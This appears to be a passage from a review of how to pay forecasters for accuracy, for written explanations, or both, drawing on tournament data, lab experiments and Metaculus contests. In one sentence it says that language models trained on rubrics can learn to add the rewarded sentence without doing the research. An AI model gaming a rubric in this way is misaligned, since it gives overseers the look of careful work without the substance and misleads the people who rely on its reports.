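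The score correlated .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. A version fitted to forecasters' season averages correlated .51 with their accuracy. Older text-analysis tools, combined in the same way, had correlations of .06 and .39. If scores and accuracy both followed a bell curve, a correlation of .19 would mean that the better-scored of two forecasts was more accurate about 56% of the time, and .51 would mean that the better-scored of two forecasters was more accurate about 67% of the time. The correlation is lower for single forecasts largely because luck has a large effect on one outcome but averages out over a season.

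Karvetski and colleagues also compared the text score with a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season as predictors of accuracy. The text score was slightly more informative for single forecasts (.16 against .13), but the track record was clearly better for accuracy over a whole season (.70 against .55). The text is therefore most useful to a buyer who has no track record to consult.

Some of this predictive power may come from the forecast itself, because the prompt gave GPT-4o the probability along with the explanation. "Forecast and Rationale Align", which measures whether the probability fits the explanation, had the largest positive weight for single forecasts. "Extreme Confidence" had the largest negative weight, and a model can often recognize it from the probability alone.

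The scores also depend on the whole list of patterns being in the prompt. When the team asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time, its answers matched those it gave with the full list only 60% of the time. It marked 497 of 500 explanations as showing clear evidence of a mismatch with the forecast, far more than when it scored all sixty patterns together. A designer who borrows only a few patterns can't assume they will work as they did in the study. Changing the model mattered less. With the full list, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced correlations of .15 and .54.

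### Human raters

In the tournament's last season, the organizers showed some explanations to forecasters on a parallel platform. These forecasters rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5, according to how well it followed the tournament's training guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings each.

The average rating correlated at .07 with forecast accuracy, while the pattern score, fitted only on earlier seasons, correlated at .23. Among the 141 forecasters with enough rated explanations, the correlations were .40 and .50, a difference that could be due to chance.

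Length explains much of the variation in the ratings. The square root of an explanation's word count correlated at .62 with its average rating and −.03 with accuracy. In the full set of 55,463 explanations, the correlation between length and accuracy was within .01 of zero. A joint reward that used these ratings as Q would have encouraged forecasters to write more.

The raters were right to like explanations with verifiable facts and to dislike appeals to gut feeling. They erred mostly in how much they let each feature count. They gave length far too much weight and extreme confidence almost none, although extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast.

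But the comparison is a little unfair to the judges, who saw the explanation without the probability and so could not notice when a 97% forecast rested on a thin argument. Hiding the probability keeps a judge from distorting the forecast, as in the agreement dilemma, but it may also make the ratings less informative.

The raters also disagreed with each other. When two raters had rated at least 100 of the same explanations, their ratings had an average correlation of .33. They agreed 69% of the time on whether an explanation deserved more than a 3, which is not much more than chance would produce. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present, though that is a narrower question than whether an explanation is useful.

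Averaging ratings reduces the effect of random disagreement between raters. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, averaging about eight such raters would bring reliability to .8, where 1 means no random disagreement. But averaging doesn't remove a taste that the raters share, so if all eight like long explanations, their average rating will reliably favor long explanations.

Human judgment did better on a second dataset, from an experiment on forecasting in teams. Its 24 questions were about quantities, such as prices or counts, instead of yes-or-no events. Karvetski and colleagues applied the weights from the old tournament without refitting them. The questions resolved in the summer of 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the answers couldn't have been in that data, as they might have been for events between 2011 and 2015.

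| Explanations | Measure of quality | Correlation with accuracy, single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, all 55,463 | Sixty patterns | .19 | .51 |
| | Older text tools | .06 | .39 |
| Tournament, 5,190 with ratings | Sixty patterns | .23 | .50 |
| | Human ratings | .07 | .40 |
| Team experiment, 42,809 | Sixty patterns | .16 | .46 |
| | Human ratings | .19 | .33 |

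For single forecasts, the human ratings did slightly better than the patterns this time. Raters now judged how helpful each explanation was for updating their own forecasts. That may be a better question than whether an explanation follows a set of guidelines, but it is hard to be sure because the forecasters, the forecasting questions and the measure of accuracy had also changed. Raters still favored longer explanations, with a correlation of .53 between ratings and the square root of word count.

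### A floor or a graded bonus

The pattern score was informative mainly at the low end of its scale, which a single correlation does not show. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the 55,463 forecasts into nine equal groups by pattern score. The lowest group did worse than the local crowd by 0.13 on the Brier score, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy improved by 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three. The result was the same for human ratings in the tournament, where accuracy improved somewhat at the bottom of the scale but did not differ detectably across the middle or the top.

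Part of the reason is probably arithmetic. Suppose an event's true probability is 60% and the crowd says 65%. A perfect forecaster beats the crowd's expected Brier score by only 0.0025, while someone who reports 100% does worse than the crowd by 0.1575. In this case a forecaster can do much worse than the crowd but only slightly better, so there is more for a measure of bad forecasting to detect. The text may also matter, because a weak explanation often has a visible fault, such as a sweeping claim that rests on one news story. The difference between a good forecast and an excellent one may be a judgment that 60% is closer to the truth than 70%, which is hard to see in a written explanation.

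This favors using the measure as a minimum standard. An organizer could return the weakest explanations for another attempt, or pay the same small bonus for every explanation that passes. A graded bonus would pay more for an explanation in the top group than for one in the middle, even though the forecasts in the two groups are almost equally accurate. It would also encourage forecasters to keep polishing their explanations well past the point where polish indicates a more accurate forecast.

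A forecaster whose explanation falls below the floor should still receive her accuracy payment. If she would lose it, she could gain by changing her forecast to one she can explain well enough to pass. The floor should also be low enough that an ordinary explanation of an honest forecast passes.

The case for grading explanations is stronger when an organizer averages the scores of many explanations by the same person. In the tournament, forecasters with higher average scores were more accurate even in the middle and top groups, though accuracy rose more slowly there than at the bottom. The researchers also used the scores to choose which of the first thirty forecasts on a question to combine. Selecting forecasters with high average scores improved the combined forecast in several versions of the test. Selecting individual forecasts with high scores did little, especially when the researchers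 combined them by taking the median, which already limits the influence of outliers. The team experiment is a partial exception, because its human ratings separated better from worse single forecasts across the whole range.

### Rewarding the patterns

These correlations come from people who had never seen the sixty patterns. Once forecasters are paid for explanations that show a pattern, they have a reason to write that way whether or not they reason that way.

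Suppose 100 people forecast Ruth's budget vote. Half of them look up parliament's record and have an expected Brier score of 0.18, while the other half don't and have 0.24. With no bonus, 40 of the people who looked up the record mention it in their explanations, as do 5 of the others, who heard about it from a colleague. Those who mention it have an expected average of 0.187, compared with 0.229 for the rest, so mentioning the record is a useful sign of accuracy. If the buyer then offers a bonus for citing the record and all 100 people cite it, the overall average is still 0.21, but the citation no longer helps identify the more accurate forecasters.

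The bonus would work if it led people to look up the record before choosing their number. That depends on how much easier it is to add the sentence than to do the research, and for most of the sixty patterns adding the sentence is easy. Language models trained on rubrics can also learn to add the sentence without doing the research. Other patterns may predict accuracy only because careful people tend to write that way, in which case paying for them wouldn't make anyone more careful.

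Karvetski and colleagues warn that explanations may contain justifications made up after the fact and may omit reasoning that is hard to put into words. They also say their results don't show that the patterns improve judgment.

The study's closest approach to a causal test is an experiment within the tournament that randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. Among newcomers, 214 people had the training and 199 did not. The trained group scored higher on five patterns, including statistical reasoning and the use of facts, and wrote 42.5 words per explanation, compared with 29 in the untrained group. Yet the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical. So pattern scores can rise without a measurable gain in accuracy, even when the intervention teaches real techniques instead of rewarding the appearance of them.

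The sample was small for detecting a modest effect. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used more of the tournament's data and did find that training improved accuracy, by 0.09 standard deviations. In the same analysis, judging forecasters on their reasoning lengthened each explanation by about 21 words but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations.

The pattern score could also distort forecasts if an organizer paid forecasters directly for it. Suppose Ruth believes an event is 98% likely. She loses points for extreme confidence if she writes that it is almost certain, and for a mismatch between text and number if she writes something more cautious. She might avoid both penalties by reporting 85% with a cautious paragraph. A separate pattern adds points for calling an outcome inevitable or impossible, which would offset some of this. The penalty for confidence was a sensible guess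 in the study about which forecasts would fail, but if it determined payment, it would also penalize justified confidence.

### Right forecasts, wrong reasons

An argument from false or irrelevant facts can get full marks on a checklist, because a checklist covers only the text. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tried to check the substance. They collected 345 questions whose answers were already known and used 120 of them to test forecasting agents, which are language models with tools such as search. Each agent was given a simulated date and could search only articles published before that date.

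After an event, another set of models gathers articles about what happened and builds a map of the events that led to the outcome. The test then scores each agent on whether its forecast was right, what share of its sources appear in the later collection, and how many of the five most important events appear in its own map of causes.

Memory is the clearest case of a right answer reached for an invalid reason. Without any search, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the 120 questions correctly. But 65 of those questions had opened before its training data ended, so the data might have covered the events. On the other 55, it was right 52.7% of the time. Rewarding accuracy on all 120 questions would have partly rewarded recall, and a fluent causal explanation alongside the answer would have made that recall look like analysis.

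Relevant sources were a weak sign of a correct forecast. When agents could search but didn't have to build a map, 63.7% of the sources behind correct forecasts were relevant, compared with 61.5% for wrong ones. When agents also built a map, the gap was wider, at 62.6% against 48.0%. Even then, one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had slightly better sources when it was wrong, though on only 68 questions.

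These small gaps mean that the accuracy score and the evidence score measure largely different things, so a buyer who cares about evidence has reason to check it separately. The gaps don't prove that the right forecasts were lucky or badly reasoned. The test counts a binary forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%, so a well-researched forecast of 60% will be wrong four times in ten.

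Requiring the map lowered the accuracy of agents that searched from 68.8% to 64.4%. Chi and colleagues suggest that agents can find relevant events and still fail to turn them into a good probability. Requiring more elaborate reasoning may therefore improve documentation but make forecasts slightly worse.

The reference maps contain errors. When people checked 492 of their events, they accepted 68% and rejected 23% for factual errors, including events that seem never to have happened. The matching is also strict. An agent gets credit for an event only if its wording is similar to the reference and its date is within seven days. Agents that searched and built maps recovered only about 10% of the key events on average.

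Hindsight is a larger problem for a joint reward, because the models build the reference only after they know the outcome. The small party's threat is a good reason for Ruth to go no higher than 60%. If the party backs down and the budget passes, the threat may not be among the five most important events, and Ruth would get no credit for mentioning it. Adding a rating like this to her Brier score would not give her a reason to change her probability, but it would encourage her to write only about the events that lead to the likelier outcome.

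## Paying human forecasters for accuracy, reasoning or both

Forecasters who know their reasoning is being scored may reason differently or only write differently. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this in the final season of the 2011–2015 tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, they randomly divided 1,850 forecasters into groups held accountable for different things and followed them for ten months. The season had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Forecasters could revise their probabilities and explanations until each question resolved.

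Psychologists call this arrangement accountability, meaning that people expect to answer to someone for what they do. Under outcome accountability, forecasters answered only for their accuracy. Under process accountability, they answered for how they made their forecasts, and the organizers told them that bad luck on a question would not hurt their scores. Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and process counted equally, so this group came closest in the experiment to a joint reward.

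Everyone first took the same 90-minute course, which taught techniques such as finding a comparison class and reviewing past mistakes. The outcome group therefore also knew the recommended methods but wasn't scored on using them. Chang and colleagues describe scores, rankings and feedback as incentives, but no cash bonuses, so the experiment tested the effects of being judged and applies to payment only by extension.

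### The process score

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from forecasters' behavior. The researchers searched the previous three seasons for habits that correlated with accuracy and chose four: how many forecasts a person made per question, how many links they put in each explanation, how many news links they clicked on the platform, and how many of their own comments they marked as especially useful. The four counted equally. Each was on a logarithmic scale, so going from one link to two added as much as going from ten to twenty. The lowest scorer on this half got 0 and the highest got 50. For forecasters in teams, it also included a few other measures, such as how many replies they wrote.

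The other half came from ratings by forecasters outside the competition, who scored explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well they applied the training. An average of about eleven people rated each explanation without seeing its author's name or probability, and the researchers adjusted for harsh and lenient raters. Karvetski and colleagues later found a correlation of only .07 between what appear to be the same ratings and the accuracy of single forecasts.

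The organizers explained the general method behind the behavior score but kept the exact variables secret. The secrecy probably mattered, since clicking on a news link takes no effort.

### Accuracy in the three groups

Chang and colleagues compared the groups by averaging all the forecasts within each one and scoring the average with the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score.

| Group | Brier score of the averaged forecast (0 to 2, lower is better) | Readings after which the reader updated |
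|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The hybrid crowd did worse than the outcome crowd by 0.020, and the process crowd did worse by 0.053. On the 0-to-1 scale, the hybrid crowd's gap is 0.010, which is what Ruth loses in expectation by reporting 70% when she believes 60%.

Differences at the individual level were much smaller. Forecasters in the process group were slightly less accurate than those in the outcome group, by 0.018, and the hybrid and outcome groups did not detectably differ. The estimate for the hybrid group was better by 0.002, with a standard error of 0.009. This is consistent with a true loss of accuracy of about 0.016, so the experiment can't rule out that hybrid scoring hurt individuals almost as much as process scoring did. Effects this small can also change direction between analyses, and Karvetski, Meinel and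 colleagues found a slight gain from judging forecasters on their reasoning.

The process group kept up with the outcome group on early questions but fell behind on later ones. Chang and colleagues think that people learn which methods work from accuracy scores, while people judged on following a method tend to stay with it. But some of the gap may be due to the process group getting its accuracy scores later. The outcome group received new accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group received a process score once a month and learned how questions had resolved, but didn't get a breakdown of its Brier scores until the end of the season.

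In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended techniques more often were more accurate. But the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate.

The process group forecast surprisingly well. Its scores did not depend on the probabilities, so a member could have answered 50% to everything, which earns 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, without penalty. The crowd's 0.330 suggests that most of these volunteers tried to forecast accurately anyway. The experiment was therefore an easy test for hybrid scoring, since people who forecast carefully for no reward are unlikely to distort a probability for a few extra points. Analysts whose salaries depended on the score might be more willing to do so.

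Another group was not accountable to anyone. Its averaged forecasts scored 0.411, worse than the 0.282 of a group on the same platform that was accountable for outcomes. The difference may not be due to accountability alone, because the unaccountable forecasters also had no training or feedback. The researchers had not randomized them together with the main groups, and they warn that the comparison is poorly matched.

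### What readers gained

The people who rated the explanations were also forecasting the same questions, so the researchers could see whether an explanation led raters to change their forecasts. For every thousand readings, outcome explanations produced 82 updates, hybrid explanations 99 and process explanations 106. In all groups, 85% of updates made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average gain per update was similar.

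Readers therefore benefited more because they made more updates, while each update was no better than before. The hybrid and process groups may have included more information in their explanations, or they may have become better at persuading. If the 17 additional updates from hybrid explanations had come from persuasion alone and had no effect on accuracy on average, the gain per update would have fallen by about 17%. Chang and colleagues detected no fall, which favors the first interpretation, but they might easily have missed one of that size. They also warn that people may misjudge how much they learn from each other's explanations.

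Hybrid scoring gave readers about a fifth more updates than outcome scoring but made the crowd's forecast slightly worse. Compared with process scoring, it gave readers 7% fewer updates but improved the crowd's score by 0.033. Someone who already scores forecasters on their reasoning therefore has good reason to score accuracy too. Whether to add a reasoning score to an accuracy score depends on whether anyone will read the explanations.

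### The hybrid score as a joint reward

The raters never saw the probabilities, and none of the four behaviors depended on them. Q in the earlier formula therefore did not vary with p, and a hybrid forecaster had no reason to change her forecast to improve her rating. In this case, theory predicts that the hybrid scheme reduces accuracy by taking time away from research, and the crowd's slightly worse score is consistent with that. An organizer who asks judges to check that the explanation supports the number is using a different scheme, which introduces the distortions that come from rewarding agreement. The experiment provides no evidence about that scheme.

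Equal weighting also provides little evidence about λ. The researchers rescaled the process score so that the worst and best forecasters were at the two ends of the scale. The value of a better paragraph, measured in Brier points, therefore depended on how much everyone's scores varied. Chang and colleagues tried only the 50/50 split and name the choice of weights as an open question. They also had only one chance to design the process score, and acknowledge that other guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group.

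Nobody measured whether the explanations described how forecasters actually reached their forecasts. Ruth's paragraph for the forecast she copied from a betting site could have earned a good process score if she had added a couple of links. The monthly feedback included examples of highly rated explanations, which she could have imitated.

### How explaining changes a forecast

So far, Ruth's belief has stayed fixed while she decides what to report and what to write. Psychologists have found that writing an explanation can change the belief itself. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. Koehler argues that to explain something, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. While doing this, they frame the problem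 around that possibility, interpret evidence in its favor and search less for alternatives. Hirt and Markman describe the same effect for hypothetical future events and call it explanation bias.

Paying for explanations as well as accuracy can create a problem that a proper scoring rule can't correct. Suppose Ruth thinks an event is 60% likely but argues for 80% because that makes a cleaner story, which judges like. After writing it, she may believe 70%. Reporting 70% is now honest, and the Brier score gives her no reason to return to 60%, even though she changed her mind because of the writing, not new evidence. A forecaster who settles on a number before writing avoids some of this, unless she revises it later.

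Explaining an answer one already holds seems to do less harm. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked 200 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People are usually overconfident on such questions. In earlier studies, people who said they were 90% sure were right about 75% of the time. After choosing an answer, some volunteers wrote the best reason for it, some the best reason against it, and some one of each. They then stated the probability that they were right.

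Writing a supporting reason made no difference. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people already think of supporting reasons when they judge how sure they are, so the instruction added nothing. Writing an opposing reason brought the probabilities closer to the share of answers that were right. It was also harder to do, and 11 of the 66 people in that group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. (Including them didn't change the result.)

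The people who wrote one reason on each side improved only slightly, possibly by chance. Their opposing reasons were often weak and tended to qualify the supporting reason instead of standing on their own. If a rubric asks for considerations on both sides, forecasters can meet the requirement with a token objection that doesn't improve their forecasts.

More thorough instructions worked better. In another experiment, 68 people answered one set of questions normally. For a second set, they listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated its strength before choosing. Their probabilities were markedly more accurate on the second set, though the extra time may have contributed, since they spent about three minutes on each question. All of this concerned facts, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome, where memory plays a larger part than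 in forecasting.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that giving reasons can also make judgments worse. They had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated choice. The ratings of the students who gave reasons correlated .11 with those of trained experts, compared with .55 for the other students. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and those who analyzed their reasons again made choices further from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler argue that people concentrate on the reasons they can put into words, which may not be the ones that matter. Asking students to evaluate every attribute of every course also worsened their choices, but by making the courses seem more alike.

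The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives several reasons to be cautious about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have relied on whatever features they could remember. In an early version, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed with the experts more, but five is far too few to draw a conclusion from. Taste is also unusually hard to put into words, whereas a parliament's record of passing budgets is easy to describe. And a student who disagrees with an expert about jam is not necessarily wrong, while a forecast can be checked against the outcome.

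In the jam study, the students' reasons closely matched their ratings. A student who praised a jam for its fruitiness rated it highly. Wilson and Schooler believe that the reasons changed the ratings, and if so, the match resulted from writing the reasons down. Similarly, anyone who checks explanations against forecasts may find a perfect match because the forecaster changed the forecast while writing the explanation.

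Often, though, having to explain makes little difference to accuracy. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had 144 people learn to estimate the toxicity of imaginary bugs from features such as leg length and the number of spots. Everyone earned money for accuracy. One group also had to explain 20 of its 250 practice estimates, at unpredictable moments, and could win a €50 voucher. Their chance of winning was higher if another person could closely reproduce their estimates from the explanations, so this group had a small reward for explaining well on top of its pay for accuracy.

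On new bugs, people who had to explain their estimates were off by an average of 6.2 points on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.5 for those who did not. The scores varied so much that the data still favored no effect. In a second experiment, with 110 people and a simpler rule for toxicity, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8, respectively. Explaining only changed people's confidence, which dropped on the estimates they had just explained.

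A difference in tasks may explain why that drop seems to contradict Koehler's result. Koehler's participants explained why something would be true, which led them to favor that possibility. Hoffmann and colleagues asked people how they had reached an estimate, and people who try to write down their method may notice how little of one they had. An organizer might therefore do better to ask "How did you get to 60%?" than "Why will the budget pass?", although none of these studies compared the two requests directly.

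### Fortified Essays and comment prizes

Forecasting platforms have mostly paid for accuracy and relied on forecasters to explain their reasoning voluntarily. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons are often worth more than their forecasts and that existing incentives waste most of that value. The post promotes a forecasting system built around written reasons, but Metaculus had reported a similar problem on its own site. By November 2021, 151 of its users had made 3,503 forecasts about nuclear risk, but Metaculus wrote in the rules for its *Szilard Fortified Essay Contest* that comments explaining such forecasts were uncommon, rarely went into depth and earned no direct reward.

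Dempsey and Wainwright reasoned that decision-makers have trouble using a bare number, however accurate it is. Their remedy, described in *Introducing Fortified Essays & Incentive-Compatible Kelly Strategy for Metaculus Tournaments*, was the Fortified Essay, a persuasive essay with Metaculus forecasts embedded in the text. Judges, usually experts in the field, awarded separate prizes for the essays, while a formula determined the accuracy prizes.

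In 2022, Metaculus offered larger prizes for essays on the future of AI (Metaculus, *AI Progress Essay Contest*). It has also paid for shorter comments alongside forecasts, both in a tournament on long-term trends such as life expectancy and carbon emissions (Metaculus, *Forecasting Our World in Data*) and in a student contest run with the research organization RAND (Metaculus, 2025).

| Contest | Money for accuracy | Money for writing | What judges looked for in the writing |
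|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk essays, 2021 | None | $1,000 | Evidence, transparent reasoning, understanding, readability |
| AI essays, 2022 | None | $6,500 | Quality, including originality and readability (two thirds); relevance (one third) |
| Our World in Data, 2022 | $16,000 | $4,000 | Sound reasoning, useful information, errors in the community's thinking |
| RAND student contest, 2025 | $7,000 | $3,000 | Clarity, substance, usefulness to decision-makers |

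Neither essay contest paid for accuracy. Many of the forecasts concerned events decades away, so the judges had to judge the essays without knowing the outcomes. The criteria also favored essays that were enjoyable to read and, for the AI prizes, original. An essay arguing that the existing forecasts were about right, for the usual reasons, would have been at a disadvantage even if it was correct.

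The essays also had a different purpose from Ruth's paragraph. Entrants had to cite at least three forecasts from a Metaculus project and draw out what the community's forecasts implied, so an essayist could explain a probability other people had produced. Such an essay can't faithfully explain the forecast, but it can still give a reader sound background. Writers in the nuclear contest were at least asked for "transparent reasoning", which meant being open about their own arguments.

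In the Our World in Data tournament, Metaculus paid for accuracy on questions about 2023 and 2025 and for comments on questions about 2032, 2052 and 2122. Three staff members rated the comments out of ten, and the best 19 won between $100 and $500 each. Because the comment prizes covered only the long-term questions, they gave forecasters no reason to distort their short-term forecasts. They could still distort the long-term ones. One way to impress the judges was to explain clearly why one's forecast differed from the community's, which gave forecasters a reason to differ, and the long-term questions had no accuracy prize to offset that incentive.

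The RAND contest paid for both accuracy and reasoning on the same 21 questions. According to RAND, two of the six people who won money for comments were also among the five most accurate forecasters, but the two most successful commenters, with 13 and 6 winning comments, were not. Six winners are too few to show whether writing comments took time from forecasting or attracted different people.

Each winning comment earned $200, up to a limit of $1,600 per person. The most accurate forecaster won $927, or about $44 per question, so one winning comment earned about as much as that forecaster did on four or five questions. Even if the prizes are announced separately, a student who can win both has reason to weigh one against the other. If the student's honest forecast is 60% but the comment that would impress the judges better fits a forecast of 80%, the student faces the same choice as Ruth,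 with $200 at stake for the comment.

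## Paying an explanation for improving a reader's forecast

An organizer can ask a reader for a probability before and after reading an explanation, then score both forecasts once the outcome is known. Paying the writer based on the difference in score ties the reward to the outcome, whereas comment prizes reward text that judges like. This difference, called the reader improvement, measures whether the explanation is useful.

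### The price of a better forecast

Suppose Omar, who works for the buyer, gives the budget a 50% chance of passing. He reads an explanation and moves to 70%. If the budget passes, his log score is better by ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336. If it fails, his score is worse by 0.511. If the true chance is 70%, the expected gain is

0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082.

If writing the explanation takes effort worth 0.05, the organizer must pay more than 0.05/0.082 = 0.61 per unit of gain. At that rate, the writer receives about 0.21 if the budget passes and owes 0.31 if it fails. Adding a fixed fee could cover this loss without changing which explanation pays best.

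If the explanation persuades Omar too well and moves his forecast to 90%, his expected log score is 0.071 worse than if he had never read it.

The formula is a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2003 for prediction markets, where people bet on events. Each participant replaces the current probability with a new one and earns the new score minus the old. If a series of explanations takes Omar from 50% to 70%, then 65%, then 80%, the organizer's total payment is for the move from 50% to 80%, because the scores in between cancel. When the reader starts at 50%, the total can't exceed 0.69 per unit of the rate, however many people write explanations.

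Late explanations earn very little under this rule. A writer who correctly moves Omar's forecast from 70% to 72% raises Omar's expected score by about 0.001, so the organizer would have to pay about 52 per unit to cover the same effort. Raising the rate for latecomers also removes the cap on the total.

### The deliberation mechanism

Srinivasan and colleagues' deliberation mechanism is a complete scheme built around this payment. It adds a supervisor, a reader who has no information of their own and reports to the buyer.

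1. An expert arrives, reads all earlier reports and the supervisor's past forecasts, and forms a belief.
2. The expert sends the supervisor a probability and, at some cost in effort, an explanation.
3. The supervisor updates and reports a new probability to the buyer. Then the next expert arrives.
4. After the event, the buyer pays the supervisor the log score of every forecast along the way, minus the score of the starting probability.
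5. The buyer pays each expert the change in the supervisor's log score at that expert's turn, multiplied by a rate.

The supervisor needs explanations because experts' information partly overlaps. Suppose the starting probability is 50%, and Ruth and a second analyst both say 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1). If their evidence is entirely separate, the supervisor should multiply their odds to get 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If they both relied only on the same newspaper column, the answer is 60%. In general, the supervisor should divide the product of their odds by the odds that the shared evidence alone would justify. If the column alone justifies 55%, the answer is 65%. If the column points against passage and alone justifies 45%, each analyst must have separate evidence strong enough to outweigh it, and the answer is 73%.

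Without explanations, the supervisor can only correct for the usual amount of overlap in experts' information. In the model, if any two experts share a fraction ρ of their information, t bare forecasts carry as much evidence as t/(1 + (t − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is one half, ten experts count as 1.8, and no number of experts counts as more than 2. Explanations let the supervisor count each piece of evidence once. If the overlap is a single stock of facts that everyone knows, ten experts count as 5.5, and the total keeps growing as more are added. If later experts quickly run out of new things to say, the limit can still be 2, but the supervisor reaches it with fewer experts. Explanations make no difference if experts share all of their information or none of it.

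An expert would still send only a number if given the choice. That number already combines everything she has read with what she knows, so the supervisor adopts it whether or not she explains it. An explanation helps the next expert but doesn't raise the first expert's pay.

The supervisor benefits because better-informed experts later give it better forecasts to pass on. The solution is for the supervisor to commit in advance to ignoring any forecast without an explanation. A forecast alone then earns nothing, while a forecast with an explanation earns a positive amount on average if the rate is high enough. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts with honest explanations are then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by deviating while everyone else is honest and believed.

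This commitment is hard to keep. If a trusted expert sends a forecast of 70% without an explanation and the supervisor's own forecast is 50%, ignoring the expert lowers the supervisor's expected score by 0.082. Software can enforce the rule by rejecting an empty text box, but forecasters can enter anything, and thousands of entries in the 2011–2015 tournament were copies of "Affirming prior forecast".

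The rate also covers an expert's effort only on average across the findings she might make. If Ruth's research confirms the supervisor's current forecast, she expects to earn nothing by writing it up, even though the buyer might be glad to know. The mechanism is still theoretical, and its designers name experiments as the next step.

### Invented reasons that pay equally well

In this equilibrium, an honest forecast is strictly best for the expert, but some dishonest explanations pay her as much as an honest one. Her pay depends on the supervisor's final probability, and any explanation consistent with her forecast produces the same one. If Ruth copied 60% from a betting site, she earns as much by writing a paragraph about parliament's budget record as by admitting that she copied.

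The scheme does deal with the other form of rationalization. Ruth reported 80% when she believed 60% because her explanation had to agree with her forecast, and a judge's higher rating made up for the lost accuracy. This scheme seems to impose a similar requirement, since other participants ignore an explanation that doesn't fit its number. But an explanation for 80% would move the supervisor to 80% and worsen the expected score, with no rating to make up for it.

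Srinivasan and colleagues propose giving each expert a share in the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, to make honest explanations strictly best too. They reason that only a true explanation lets later experts combine the evidence properly, so a false one would reduce the expert's share. They don't work out how large the share should be.

Suppose the second analyst used the same betting site as Ruth, and the true chance is 60%. Ruth's forecast moves the supervisor from 50% to 60%, an expected gain of 0.020 in log score. If she names the site, the second analyst sees that he has nothing to add. If she writes about the budget record instead, he treats her forecast as separate evidence and reports 69%. That mistake lowers the supervisor's expected score by 0.019, almost all of the gain from Ruth's forecast. If Ruth has a 10% share in later accuracy, she loses 0.0019 for inventing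 her reasons.

But if nobody after Ruth uses the betting site, nobody counts it twice, and her invented explanation doesn't reduce her pay. The last expert has no later readers to mislead, and neither does a forecaster who writes for a single buyer. The record Ruth looked up afterwards may also help later experts more than admitting that she copied her forecast from a betting site would. She might earn the most by mentioning both, but she has no reason to disclose which one produced her forecast.

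The gap arises because the model defines an explanation as a list of the information an expert has, and assumes that her belief combines all of it correctly. This excludes facts that she knows but didn't use, and facts that she found after choosing her number. Giving experts a share in later accuracy therefore penalizes explanations that are empty or that mislead others about the evidence. It doesn't penalize Ruth for presenting a true and useful fact as the reason for a forecast she made on other grounds. Detecting that requires a different kind of test.

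### Payment without an outcome

Some questions never resolve, such as how many deaths a rejected policy would have prevented, and others take decades. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the outcome with the forecast of someone better informed. People report in sequence, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, the market runs for 20 reports on average. The organizer then scores all but a few of the forecasts against the final one.

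If the final forecast is f and Ruth reported p, she earns f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p). Her best report is the average value she expects f to have. If she thinks later forecasters will know everything she knows and more, that average is her own belief, so she does best by reporting it honestly. If she expected them to end up higher, she should already have raised her own forecast.

A similar version of the deliberation mechanism, in which the buyer also acts as supervisor, pays experts for moving the buyer towards the buyer's own eventual belief. Srinivasan and colleagues expect misleading explanations to be especially hard to sustain, since later experts can correct them, but this requires that later experts don't share the mistake. If Ruth believes 60% but expects everyone after her to settle at 80% because the story is appealing, she does best by reporting 80%. She is then like Prendergast's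 employee, whose pay depends on matching the boss's opinion.

The evidence for self-resolving markets is thin. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The researchers settled it at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the replications, but the traders had expected real results to determine their pay, so its success isn't evidence for self-resolving markets. The review compares an ordinary market settled this way to a bubble, since nothing outside the market anchors its prices.

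A related method has done better. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict the median forecast of a separate group. In a randomized experiment, these forecasters were about as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Both groups were more accurate than forecasters who weren't accountable for either kind of prediction.

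The method can reward laziness if all the forecasters expect each other to be lazy. In one of the paper's examples, three people must guess how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They can win by all doing serious research and saying 500 million, or by all saying zero without doing any. If one forecaster is known to always work hard, the lazy solution no longer works, because the others must also work hard to match her answer.

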